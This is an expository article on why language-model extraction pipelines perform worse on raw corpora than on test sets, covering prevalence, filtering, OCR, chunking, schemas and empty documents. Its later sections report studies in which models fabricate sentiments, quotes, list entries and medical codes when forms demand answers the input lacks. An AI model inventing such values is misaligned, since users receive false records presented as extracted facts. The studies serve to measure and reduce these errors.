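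Errors in noisy data can inflate a measured effect as well as weaken it, so a result from such data isn't necessarily a conservative estimate, though people who use it often assume so. Huang and colleagues found both outcomes when they compared real announcements with detected events, some of which were false. Five seconds after an event, the price had moved in its eventual direction by an average of 0.79 hundredths of a percent for the real announcements and 0.48 for the detected events, so the false detections diluted the effect. They then divided these averages by the average size of the move after two hours, to see how much of the reaction came early. This gave 6.8% for the real announcements and 8.2% for the detected events. The false detections inflated this share because their later moves were small, which lowered the denominator proportionally more than the numerator.

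The same can happen with extracted text. If an extractor keeps pairing methotrexate with asthma, the disease the drug was treating in the earlier example, the database will show a strong association that doesn't exist. It will also understate the share of methotrexate records that mention pneumonia, a real side effect.

### When the error rates change too

The 19% precision in the running example assumes that the false positive rate is the same on the corpus as on the test set, which often isn't true. The rate is an average over different kinds of empty passage, so it changes with the mix. Suppose the extractor returns something from 10% of the empty passages that mention a drug and from 0.1% of those that don't. If a fifth of the empty test passages mention a drug, the overall false positive rate is about 2%. If only 1% of the empty passages in the corpus mention one, the rate there is about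 0.2% and precision is 71%. If 60% mention one, the rate is about 6% and precision is 7%.

Medical tests show a similar effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about one in three of which found that error rates varied with prevalence. In the pooled results, tests had lower false positive rates where the disease was rarer. This helps precision and might make up for low prevalence.

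To keep a precision of 0.979 with the same recall when prevalence goes from 50% to 0.5%, a classifier needs a false positive rate 199 times lower. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that decide which abstracts are relevant to a medical review. The small test set had 800 abstracts, 271 of them eligible. The full search results had 119,695 abstracts, also with 271 eligible. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, found 82% of the eligible abstracts in both sets, and its false positive rate fell from 3.4% to 1.8%. Its precision still dropped from 0.925 to 0.096, because the odds that an abstract was eligible were 226 times lower in the full results and the false positive rate had only about halved.

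Some of those false positives were probably reasonable decisions. An abstract counted as eligible only if the original reviewers eventually included the study, and their own abstract screening had a precision of 0.235. But the small test set used the same standard, so the standard can't explain the drop in precision.

Yu and Vydiswaran (2022), in *An Assessment of Mentions of Adverse Drug Events on Social Media*, report figures for finding tweets that mention a side effect of a drug, a task much closer to the running example. Such tweets made up about 9% of the data they used for training and validation, 4.1% of a first evaluation set and 1.9% of a second. Precision fell from 0.589 to 0.48 to 0.334. Their figures imply that the false positive rate also fell, from roughly 5% to 1.8%. Recall dropped from 0.676 to 0.479, which they partly attribute to their list of drug names, because it did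 not cover many of the drugs in the second set. So the false positive rate improved and recall worsened, and precision was still lowest where side effects were rarest.

### Filtering for relevance first

A keyword search or a lightweight classifier can discard most of the irrelevant documents before extraction, which raises the prevalence in what is left. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the passages that contain a pair and 5% of those that don't. Of the million passages, 54,250 remain, and 8.3% of them contain a pair. If the extractor's error rates stay the same, it returns 4,275 correct and 995 false records. Precision rises from 19% to 81%, and recall over the whole corpus falls from 95% to 85.5%.

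That is probably too optimistic. A filter improves precision only by removing passages on which the extractor would have made a mistake, and it removes the easy passages first, such as those about football, where the extractor would not have found a side effect anyway. In the worst case, all 19,900 passages from which the extractor wrongly reports a side effect also pass the filter, and precision is 18%, slightly lower than without the filter.

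Polak and Morgan were looking for numerical values, so they dropped every sentence without a number, which reduced 9,164 irrelevant sentences to 1,912. This saved a lot of computation but didn't change precision, because in their experience the model never returned a value from a sentence without numbers. GPT-4's precision was 90.8% when it was asked follow-up questions about whether the values were really in the text, and 42.7% when it wasn't. The questions made little difference for sentences that contained data, so nearly all the extra errors without them came from the remaining sentences with nothing to extract.

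Two language models often make the same mistakes. Sanghera and colleagues tried accepting an abstract only if both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted it. Precision rose to 0.145, from 0.068 and 0.096 for the two models alone, and recall fell to 0.69. The combined false positive rate was 0.92%. If the models' mistakes had been independent, it would have been about 0.04%, and precision would have been almost 0.8.

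Filters differ widely in how many irrelevant documents they remove. *PluriHopRAG* (2025), a system for questions whose answers are spread over many documents, has a filter that removes almost half of the irrelevant documents and loses 10% of the relevant ones. In the running example, that would raise precision from 19% to only 30%, even if the error rates stayed the same. For *PrionNER* (2026), a data set about prion diseases, GPT-5.4 selected the relevant abstracts from the results of a search. Among the abstracts that people then checked, it had kept 97.8% of the relevant ones and 18.5% of the irrelevant ones. Its precision of 87% was high largely because of the search, since more than half of the checked abstracts were relevant. If only 0.5% had been relevant, the same error rates would give a precision under 3%.

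Running a good filter on every document can take a lot of computing time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a language model, describes how its developers selected factual web documents as training data. Their best classifier would have needed more than 200,000 GPU hours for the whole corpus, so they combined it with faster ones. The combination kept about 95% of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the computing time. Filtering can also discard useful documents. In the report's sample of web pages known to be useful, 35% made it into the final selection and 24% were in the raw corpus but had been filtered out.

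Wankmüller (2022) points out in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* that such losses are in one respect worse than false records, because a researcher can remove an irrelevant document later but never sees a relevant one that the filter discarded. If the discarded documents differ from the rest, the results will be biased. A filter based on medical terms might keep what doctors write about side effects and lose what patients write. Keyword lists are especially risky, because people are bad at thinking of all the words that others use for a subject. Yu and Vydiswaran, for example, used a list of drug names to reduce 28.8 million tweets to 34,536. In their second evaluation set, which other researchers had also collected by searching for drug names, three quarters of the tweets contained no name from the list. In Wankmüller's comparison, active learning, in which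 a classifier selects the documents that people should label next, reached an F1 between 0.19 and 0.48 higher than that of keyword lists with 1,000 labelled documents.

A filter's recall also needs to be measured on the corpus itself. Caswell and colleagues' larger network kept 98.6% of the sentences in a clean test set for Ahirani, a language of western India. In the web collection for Ahirani, 49.1% of the sentences were actually Ahirani. The network removed 86.6% of the collection, and 96.4% of what remained was Ahirani. These figures imply that it kept only about 26% of the real Ahirani sentences. The samples behind them had only around 100 sentences each, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 98.6% and 26%.

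## How raw documents differ from test documents

The third premise was that the corpus contains the same kind of text as the test set. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when an extractor is tested on typed text and then run on photographed receipts. In label shift, the prevalence changes, as in the earlier example of the hospital that runs its extractor on all its notes. In concept shift, the right answer for the same words changes.

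For *ExtractBench Pro*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 100 difficult business documents to test extraction systems. One of them, a hotel statement, gives the word "hosted" a special meaning, which is a good example of concept shift. Under a rule on page 22, a company's booking for 11 or more clients counts as hosted, whatever form the company filled in. A booking on page 9 is for 30 clients but uses a gift form, so a model that goes by the form puts it in the wrong category. Overlooking this rule can make 27 of the document's 168 fields wrong.

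Stating the definition in the prompt doesn't always help. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) describes extracting names, occupations and addresses from German city directories printed between 1754 and 1870. The prompt stated that "Wittwe" (widow) is not an occupation, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still entered it as one.

A shift isn't always harmful, and a later section describes a case in which precision rose on the new collection. But changed inputs often cause trouble, because a raw document passes through several programs before it becomes a record. One program converts the scan or web page to plain text, and another may split the text into chunks. The model receives each chunk with the schema, and a last program parses the answer and adds it to a table. Test sets made of sentences from journal abstracts skip the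 first two steps.

### Turning pages into text

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts the image of a page into characters. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) measured how much this step reduces extraction accuracy by giving the same models four versions of the same documents. One version used the text from the data set's annotations, and the others came from three OCR programs. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The score measures how many words the returned value shares with the correct one, and a missing field counts as zero.

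| Source of the text | Receipts (CORD) | Receipts (SROIE) | Forms (FUNSD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.552 |
| PaddleOCR | 0.491 | 0.837 | 0.353 |
| EasyOCR | 0.277 | 0.657 | 0.141 |
| Tesseract | 0.149 | 0.674 | 0.178 |

Replacing the annotated text of the SROIE receipts with PaddleOCR's output left the share of fields the model found at 99%, but lowered the share of values that were exactly right from 69% to 57%. The resulting table has hardly any gaps, and nothing in it distinguishes the wrong values from the right ones.

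One receipt is dated 7/6/2016. PaddleOCR read the date as "7/0z018", and Qwen2.5-7B returned 7/02/2018, which looks like a normal date. On a CORD receipt, PaddleOCR read all the prices correctly but put each one a line too early, so the total of 88,000 came directly after a cheese bread that cost 7,000. The model then got three of the four item prices wrong, and the fourth was correct because the next item cost the same.

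Better prompting can't recover information lost in text recognition. Adding one to three worked examples to the prompt raised the score on PaddleOCR's version of CORD from 0.491 to 0.518 at best. Performance on clean text is also an unreliable basis for choosing a model. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the best of the five models on annotated text was not the best on recognised text.

Greif and colleagues found a much smaller loss. They gave GPT-4o the text of thirty directory pages, once as a careful human transcription and once as the output of a recognition program. Allowing for small differences in spelling, it got 91.0% of the fields right from the human transcription and 87.6% from the program's output. With exact matching, the figures were 70.4% and 65.7%. These averages leave out two of the ten directories because the model returned the wrong number of entries for them, so they don't include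 the damage from dropped or merged entries.

The two studies are largely compatible. In the directories, the recognition program got under 4% of the characters wrong, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Anvari's error rates ran from 31% to 80%, although they also count lines in the wrong order as errors. GPT-4o is also far more capable than any of Anvari's models, which have between two and eight billion parameters. The content matters as well, since a surname with one wrong letter is still easy to recognise, but one wrong digit changes a price. Comparing a few dozen scanned pages with their recognised text can show which study is the better guide to a particular corpus.

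Text recognition can get every character right and still lose part of a document's meaning. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract in which someone had crossed out a 90-day deadline and a $5,000 daily penalty and replaced them with 60 days and $2,000. The recognition program kept all the words but dropped the lines through them, so the language model received both deadlines and both penalties, with no sign of which were valid.

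Recognition accuracy drops more for tables than for ordinary text. Sun and colleagues tested ten recognition systems on 570 documents from industry. Hunyuan-OCR's score for plain text fell from 95.8 on a standard benchmark to 86.1 on these documents, while its score for tables fell from 91.8 to 52.5. PaddleOCR-VL, which did best overall, fell from 92.9 to 78.2. These drops exaggerate the problem for a typical collection, because the researchers deliberately chose many difficult documents from a pool of 10,000 that were mostly simple. They also measured the effect on question answering, but not on extraction.

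Some of the layout is easy to keep. In *VAREX*, the benchmark of government forms, text that kept the words arranged as on the page raised accuracy by 3 to 18 percentage points, more than visual information from the page did.

### Spider papers

In *ARETE*, Branco, Benedek and colleagues (2025) tested a pipeline that turns PDFs of scientific papers into tables of the places where a species has occurred. Using GPT-3.5 on 50 annotated papers, the pipeline returned 110 correct records and 10 false ones. The researchers checked all ten and found that five came from characters the text-recognition program had misread in species names or coordinates. Precision was 0.917, and would have been 0.957 without those five errors.

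A fine-tuned model, given extra training on this task, later reached an F1 of 0.958 on fewer than 40 records from the annotated corpus. The researchers then downloaded the literature on 100 randomly chosen spider species and checked the output for 50 of them. F1 was 0.704, with a precision of 0.840 and a recall of 0.607. Even these scores exclude 155 of the 321 files, which the researchers had removed because they were not mainly in English.

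Three papers, less than 5% of the sample, caused 51.5% of the missed records. Branco and colleagues blame faults such as errors in the PDFs' embedded text, possibly left over from earlier character recognition. They also mention the age of some sources. An old paper may have gone through a worse scanner, so age can matter even if the facts and vocabulary haven't changed.

Misread digits are especially harmful in coordinates. Branco and colleagues estimated each species' range as the smallest convex polygon containing all its known locations. For the 22 species with coordinates from both sources, the extracted records enlarged the range from a public database about 1,950-fold on average. Much of this increase may be real, because databases cover spiders poorly. But a few species can dominate the average, and a single misplaced point can extend a polygon across a continent. The software can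 flag outlying points, but the user decides what to do with them.

A minority of bad documents can noticeably lower the precision of the records extracted from a whole corpus. In the running example, suppose a tenth of the million passages come from poor scans, on which recall is 0.5 instead of 0.95 and the false positive rate is 0.10 instead of 0.02. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the extractor returns 4,525 correct and 27,860 false records. Precision falls from 19% to 14%, and the poor scans account for 36% of the false records.

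### Long documents

Many pipelines split long documents into chunks because the model accepts only a limited amount of text, or because shorter inputs are easier to handle. In *Problem Solved?*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) varied the chunk size for three older models that extracted names and dates from registration forms. Average F1 was 0.591 with chunks of up to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 0.650 with chunks of up to 2,048. Doubling the limit again made practically no difference.

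With the same model, tuning all the pipeline's settings raised F1 by 13.3 points on these forms and by 37.5 points on a second data set. The settings include the rule for matching answers to the reference, so part of the gain may come from more lenient scoring.

Splitting a document can separate a value from the sentence that qualifies it. One document in *ExtractBench Pro* is a report of investment holdings followed by several amendments. According to a note on page 2, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces all the earlier tables. The table on page 5 gives one holding a value of 181,170, and a restatement on page 32 changes it to 164,865. If a model receives only page 5, nothing in its input shows that the figure is out of date. Ignoring the last restatement can make 308 of the document's 3,986 fields wrong.

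Supplying the whole document doesn't guarantee that the model will apply the note. Zhang and colleagues gave complete files to every system they tested. The best, Claude Opus 5.5 running as a coding agent, got 61 of the 100 documents entirely right, with an average F1 of 93.1%. Many systems score above 95% on older benchmarks. The researchers deliberately made the documents hard, seeking tasks that few or none of their trial systems could complete perfectly, so the 61% is not an estimate of accuracy on everyday paperwork.

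That system cost 41 cents per page, or about $412,000 for a million pages. The two cheapest systems cost around one cent per page, but neither got any document entirely right, and their average F1 scores were 47% and 53%. People who test an expensive system and then process their corpus with a cheap one are changing both the model and the documents.

Document length also affects accuracy. LlamaIndex's earlier *ExtractBench*, with 370 documents, reports scores by length. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to return everything in a single answer, had an F1 of 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. Claude Opus 4.8, running as a coding agent that could work through a file piece by piece, fell only from 90.1% to 88.1%. A test on only the short documents would have put the two systems about two points apart.

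Most of the loss on long documents came from missing records, not misread ones. Someone who checks a sample of the output against the documents would therefore find mostly correct records and could easily overlook that the second half of a table is missing. In a test by the company micro1, with 225 documents averaging 358 pages, seven systems differed mainly in whether they could finish the job.

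### A schema with 369 fields

A model can find every value in a document and still produce unusable output if a program can't parse it. *ExtractBench*, a February 2026 benchmark from the company Contextual AI, has 35 PDFs, five schemas and 12,867 values to extract. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, processed every PDF, and only 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. The largest schema has 369 fields for data from a company's financial reports, and none of the 42 attempts at it produced valid output.

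The models may still have been able to read the financial reports. In 20 of the 42 attempts, the output had a comma before a closing bracket, which strict parsers reject but a simple repair program could often remove. Nobody knows how many of the values in those outputs were right. In another 19 attempts, the model returned nothing. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the two Claude models failed on all ten credit agreements because Anthropic's service did not accept PDFs of more than 100 pages, so the benchmark did not test how well they could understand the agreements.

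Providers offer a mode that forces the output to follow the schema, which ought to prevent stray commas. When Contextual AI's researchers repeated the experiment in this mode, the number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, partly because providers reject schemas they can't handle. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs, which had produced 26 valid outputs out of 42 without the mode.

The six models date from 2025, and there seem to be no published scores for newer ones on this benchmark. Newer systems can produce long outputs, though. One group of 22 documents in *ExtractBench Pro* averages about 5,500 values per document, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had F1 scores of 97.5% and 97.2% on it. Both ran as coding agents, which can assemble their output with a program and check it before returning it. Most of those values presumably come from repeated table rows rather than hundreds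 of different fields, so the test isn't quite the same. Still, the failure on the 369-field schema is no longer good evidence of what the best systems can do.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote a program to review the contracts of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that people had used its output to help decide which contracts to cancel. The program used a language model first to extract details such as each contract's total value, and then to classify whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it.

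The program assigned a value of $34 million to each of more than a thousand contracts, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It marked over 2,000 contracts as "munchable". ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of these, but this doesn't prove that the program's mistakes caused the cancellations.

The department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent" and said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, review each contract several times before the department cancels or reduces it. Lavingia acknowledged mistakes in the code but said that staff later corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended without human review.

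Several of the faults were in the pipeline. According to a companion article by ProPublica, the program passed on only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one for which the department already had a contract. Some of the documents were outdated versions with misleadingly high amounts, so even perfect extraction would have returned the wrong value. The prompt did not define important terms such as "core medical/benefits". The values did not need to be extracted, because public databases already had them.

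The model caused other errors. It sometimes mistook an irrelevant number on the page for the value of the contract. In one case, it marked every field as "not found" in a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts for moving hospital patients, but still labeled the contract munchable.

To tell the two kinds of fault apart, someone has to read the text the model received. If the text doesn't contain the right value, a better model won't find it, and the remedy is a better scan, a longer excerpt or the current version of the document. If the value is there, the fault lies with the model or the prompt. Some errors involve both. In Anvari's example, the recognition program destroyed the date on the receipt, but the model could have left the field blank instead of returning 7/02/2018.

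A count of how often each contract value occurred would have revealed the error without anyone opening a document, because it would have shown more than a thousand contracts at exactly the same price.

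## What models do when the document holds no answer

When a passage contains nothing of the kind asked for, the correct output is empty. The fourth premise is that the model returns an empty output at least as reliably on the corpus as in the test. Early work on extraction with language models gave reason to doubt this. In *GPT-NER*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to mark the locations in "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17", and it marked "Hendrix". They report that the model has a strong tendency to mark something even when a sentence has no name of the requested type.

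Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023) noticed the same tendency in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, and one of their experiments suggests how much damage it can do. GPT-4 had to decide whether candidates, such as words or phrases in a text, deserved one of the wanted labels or none. When a small trained model decided the clear cases and GPT-4 only the doubtful ones, F1 was between 62% and 74% on three data sets. When GPT-4 decided every case, F1 fell to 59.9% on the data set with three empty candidates (those that deserved no label) for each one that deserved a label, to 12.5% on the one with six, and to 5.4% on the one with 38. Some of that pattern arises because F1 is usually lower when candidates that deserve a label are rarer, and GPT-4 had no worked examples, but it must also have labelled a great many empty candidates.

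When a document holds no answer, a model may supply one partly because the request implies that it exists. "List the side effects in this passage" presupposes that there are some. A schema can go further and require an answer. If a field is required and its only permitted values are positive, negative and mixed, every valid record contains an answer. If the service also enforces the schema by blocking any token that would break the format, the model can't write that the passage gives no answer. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, uses the term "completion pressure" to describe how a prompt with a slot for every field tends to get a value for every field, including those that the document leaves out.

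A test set with few or no blank fields, like that of Tenckhoff and colleagues, can't reveal any of this, because a model that always answers loses little or nothing on it.

### One question in three formats

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on questions that the input cannot answer. The main set has 40 social media posts, each with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Because they could not see the replies, any specific answer is a fabrication.

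Every model answered in three formats. The first was a few sentences of free text. The second was a schema with an escape value, which let the model enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field blank. The third was a schema with no escape value, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote. The table gives the share of answers that were fabricated.

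| Model | Free text | Schema with an escape value | Schema without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The most striking case is GPT-5.5, which fabricated a reaction in 1 of 40 trials in free text but in every trial with the last schema. The free-text result shows that it could detect that the replies were missing.

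Haiku has a zero in the last column because it refused to fill in the form in all 40 trials and explained why in prose. Opus refused in 39 of 53. A refusal keeps false records out of the database, but a program written to read records can't parse the explanation. At Haiku's rate, a million passages of which 99.5% are empty would leave the owner with 995,000 of these failures to handle.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the fabrication. This conclusion fits GPT-5.5 much better than most of the other models. Six of the nine open-weight models already fabricated in at least 92% of their free-text answers, so adding a schema could not raise the rate much. Sonnet did slightly better with a schema than without one.

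Usman then repeated the test on five of the open-weight models with software that enforced the schema. They fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape value and in 100% with one. In about 200 trials with the escape value, they never used it for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, but they used it 12 times for a less important field, how controversial the post was. Usman infers that the models avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. Twelve cases, nine of them from one model, are weak evidence for that, but the escape value clearly did not stop these five models from fabricating.

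A second set has 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials. With the strict schema, it gave the customer's sentiment every time. For example, it answered "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from someone who had already made contact three times, which is a guess that a person might also make. GPT-5.5 never made up a quote, because the quote field accepts any text and the model could write "no quote available".

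The three Claude models fabricated nothing about the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused when given the strict schema, and Opus returned a record of its own design with the status "insufficient_data". Sonnet's fabrication rate with the strict schema was 90% on the posts and zero on the tickets, so a good result on one kind of document is weak evidence of a good result on another.

When Usman supplied the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models filled in every required field correctly for all 20 tickets. GPT-5.5 would therefore have scored perfectly on a test set made only of transcribed calls, even though the same schema led it to make up a sentiment for every call without a transcript.

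Each percentage rests on only 20 to 53 trials, and a result of 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of 91%. Usman also constructed inputs that invite a guess. A post with 12,400 likes looks as if it should have a reaction to report, whereas most passages with no answer in a raw corpus are about something else, so the 100% is not an estimate of the false positive rate on a corpus. Successors to the tested models may also behave differently.

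### Lists with a minimum length

In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to list items of a given kind from 558 real documents, including emails, meeting transcripts, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. Each document contained between zero and six such items. Sometimes a schema required at least one, three or five entries.

In one of the emails, Alan asks the recipient what percentage of their working time they expect to spend on certain matters, and adds that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess. The question is the email's only request. When required to return at least three requests, the model Qwen3.5-9B returned the question, the remark about the accounting group, and "Thanks, Alan". Recall is 1 and precision is one third. Barali and Paudel chose this example because it illustrates the problem well, so it may not be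 typical.

Across all documents with fewer items than the minimum of three or five, 34.5% of the models' lists were too long when the schema set no minimum. The share rose to 55.4% when the prompt showed a schema with a minimum but did not enforce it. The minimum did not lengthen the lists for documents that had enough items, so the models were adding entries to reach it. Even when a model had got a document exactly right without a minimum, its list became too long 35.2% of the time with one.

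For comparison, Barali and Paudel ran six larger open-weight models on hosted services, and these also lengthened their lists. The comparison included no closed models such as GPT or Claude, which may add fewer items.

Large minimums are rare. In a collection of 9,542 published schemas, only 0.3% require two or more entries in a list of this kind, but 7.7% require at least one. Even a minimum of one increases false entries when a document contains no items. On 105 such documents, the eight models returned at least one entry in 34.9% of cases with no minimum, 42.3% when the schema showed a minimum of one, and 82.4% when the software enforced it.

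The 34.9% is the most worrying of these figures for anyone with a large corpus, because the models produced those entries when they had no minimum number of entries to reach. False records increase with the number of empty passages, so at this false positive rate and a prevalence of 0.5%, the running example would have a precision of about 1.3%. A raw corpus would probably be easier, since the study's empty documents come from the same sources as the others and closely resemble them. Even so, the running example's false positive rate of 0.02 looks optimistic for models of this size on passages close to the subject.

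### Invented values and grounded errors

The reactions in Usman's experiment are invented, because nothing in the input corresponds to them. "Thanks, Alan" is a different kind of error, because it is grounded (it appears in the source document) but doesn't answer the question.

The difference matters because the most obvious automatic safeguard is to search the document for each extracted value and discard any that aren't there. This removes invented values but not "Thanks, Alan", which is in the email but isn't a request. The false pair of methotrexate and asthma from the first section would also pass, since both words are in the sentence.

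When Barali and Paudel's prompt set a minimum number of entries, 62.9% of the extra entries were grounded and 29.5% were invented. A source check would have let through 46.6%, less than the grounded share because the experiment also counted close paraphrases as grounded. The program that sorted the entries was right about only 69% of those it labeled invented, so the true share of inventions is probably somewhat below 29.5%.

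Two audits of extraction without a minimum count found even fewer inventions. In *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2023) sorted by hand the errors GPT-4 made on four tasks. Values that did not occur in the text made up at most 4.3% of the errors, while text that the answer key had not marked made up between 11.7% and 48.5%. These percentages include the items that GPT-4 missed. The paper's counts imply that, of the records GPT-4 wrongly returned, 0% to 10% were invented and 24% to 81% were unmarked text. Some of the unmarked text may well be correct but missing from the key, as happened with DocRED, and Han and colleagues also raise this possibility.

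In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) had models extract the attackers, software vulnerabilities and methods of attack from reports on computer intrusions. Two inexpensive models had recall above 0.8, but their precision was between 0.06 and 0.34. A report on one attack often mentions vulnerabilities from other attacks as background. One of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, returned an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, although the answer key never lists more than two. GPT-6.1-Sol, a far more capable model, did no better on vulnerabilities, with a precision of 0.057.

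Qian estimates that 65.6% of the false positives were background mentions, 19.9% were relevant to the attack but outside the scope of the key, and 1.2% had no support in the report. The published categories add up to 100% only if they include another 12.7% of records that match the key. Without those records, the shares are about 75%, 23% and 1.4%. These figures are inexact because they come from language models sorting a sample of 360 records. A separate text search also suggests that few false positives lacked support. It found 99.7% of the false vulnerabilities in the reports, so a source check would have removed almost none of them.

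Qian also inserted a sentence about a made-up vulnerability into reports on 45 attacks, stating that the vulnerability was unrelated to the attack. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the other inexpensive model, still linked it to the attack in 26.7% of cases, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so in 4.5%.

A system that can only copy text from its sources can still return the wrong text. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built such a system to answer questions about research papers, and they describe it as hallucination-free. In their test, 53 of 100 chunks of text were irrelevant to the question. Mistral Small, with a prompt that encouraged longer extracts, returned nothing for only 35 chunks, so it must have extracted something from at least 18 irrelevant ones. One question was how many training examples were left after downsampling in research on hate speech. Four of the systems tested extracted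 text from a chunk that described a hate speech data set in detail but didn't mention downsampling. Overall, the annotators had marked as relevant only 30% to 45% of the words that the language models extracted. The test is small, and Recski and colleagues call the annotation subjective, but disagreement about where a relevant extract begins can't explain extracts from irrelevant chunks.

Models invent answers much more often when they can't copy them from the document. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), Born, Kambhatla and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical terms, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. The summaries don't contain the codes, so the models had to recall them from their training. Between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes they returned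 do not exist in the US edition of the catalogue. When each distinct code is counted once, the share is between 19% and 55%.

The models invented codes even for phrases that have valid ones. In every version of the experiment without a lookup, at least half of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes had a valid code in the answer key. Many were abbreviations for blood tests. Telling the models exactly which phrases to code did not reduce the problem.

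A program can catch these invented codes by looking up every code in the catalogue, but like the source check, it can't catch a real code that is wrong. When the models were told which phrases to code, only 35% to 52% of the real codes they produced were correct. That figure is less reliable than the count of invented codes, because Born and colleagues sell a competing product and used it to revise the answer key.

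### What the remedies achieve

The simplest way to prevent padding is to leave the minimum out of the schema. Barali and Paudel also tested several alternatives. In the table, the middle column covers documents with fewer items than the stated count of three or five, and the last covers empty documents with a stated count of one.

| Condition | Lists that are too long | Empty documents with at least one entry |
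|---|---|---|
| No count | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum shown | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Minimum shown, with a line saying fewer is fine | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, with "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |
| "Up to" the count, in the prompt | 42.7% | 43.7% |

Telling the models that fewer items were fine cancelled the effect of the minimum on average, but the models also became more cautious and missed 24.3% of real items, compared with 17.0% when the prompt gave no count. Prompts with the phrase "up to three" produced more over-long lists than prompts with no number, though they also differed in other wording.

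Escape values had very different effects in the two studies. In Usman's test, one cut GPT-5.5's fabrication rate from 100% to 0% but hardly helped most open-weight models. In Barali and Paudel's, "N/A" reduced the share of empty documents with an entry from 82.4% to 30.0%. An escape value probably removes the pressure to fill in the form and does little else. That would be enough for GPT-5.5, which rarely fabricated in free text, but not for most of the open-weight models, which fabricated there too. Comparing a model's free-text answers with its filled forms on a few dozen empty documents would show whether the form is what causes it to fabricate.

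Forbidding the behavior in the prompt is less dependable. Usman told six models not to infer any sentiment without evidence. With the strict schema, this instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. However, phi-4, a small open-weight model, went from 100% to 0%. Each model had only ten trials.

Automatic retries can make the problem worse. Software that validates records often sends a failed one back to the model with the error message. Barali and Paudel did this once with every list shorter than the minimum, including lists that were short because the document had no more items. For those lists, the message only repeated a requirement that the document couldn't meet. After the retry, the share of them that were too long rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3, a larger model.

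Letting the model reason before answering didn't help either. When Qwen3.5-9B was shown a minimum number of items, the share of its lists that were too long rose from 43–47% without reasoning to 81–83% with it. For almost nine in ten of those over-long lists, the reasoning included a statement that there were too few items.

Another option is a verification pass, in which the model rechecks whether each extracted value is right. Wang and colleagues introduced one to catch errors like "Hendrix". On a standard set of news sentences, it raised precision from 88.5% to 89.8% and F1 from 90.0% to 90.9%, a small gain on a test where precision was already high.

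On the threat reports, how much verification helped depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged 93.3% of the true items to be related to the attack, but also 92.5% of the false ones that the report mentioned, so its check barely separated the two. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 87.1% and 50.1%. A check as accurate as GLM-5.3-Flash's would raise the precision of the running example from 19% to 29% and lower its recall from 95% to 83%. Polak and Morgan's follow-up questions worked far better, more than doubling GPT-4's precision. It is probably easier to judge whether a sentence contains a measured value than whether an attacker used a particular vulnerability.

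A narrower request can help when the model returns too much grounded text. Qian asked for only the primary entities of each report, which raised average F1 for attackers from 0.68 to 0.79 with one model and from 0.64 to 0.80 with the other, but barely helped with vulnerabilities. A limit of three items raised DeepSeek's precision on vulnerabilities from 0.060 to 0.381, but the average F1 per report barely changed, so the limit mainly shortened the longest lists.

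Born and colleagues nearly eliminated invented codes by giving the models a list of real codes to choose from. At most 0.003% of the codes were then non-existent, but precision was only 16% to 20%, compared with 68% to 72% when the models found the phrases and recalled the codes themselves. The list had five candidates per phrase, and they did not try to optimise the search that produced them, so a better search might give much better results.

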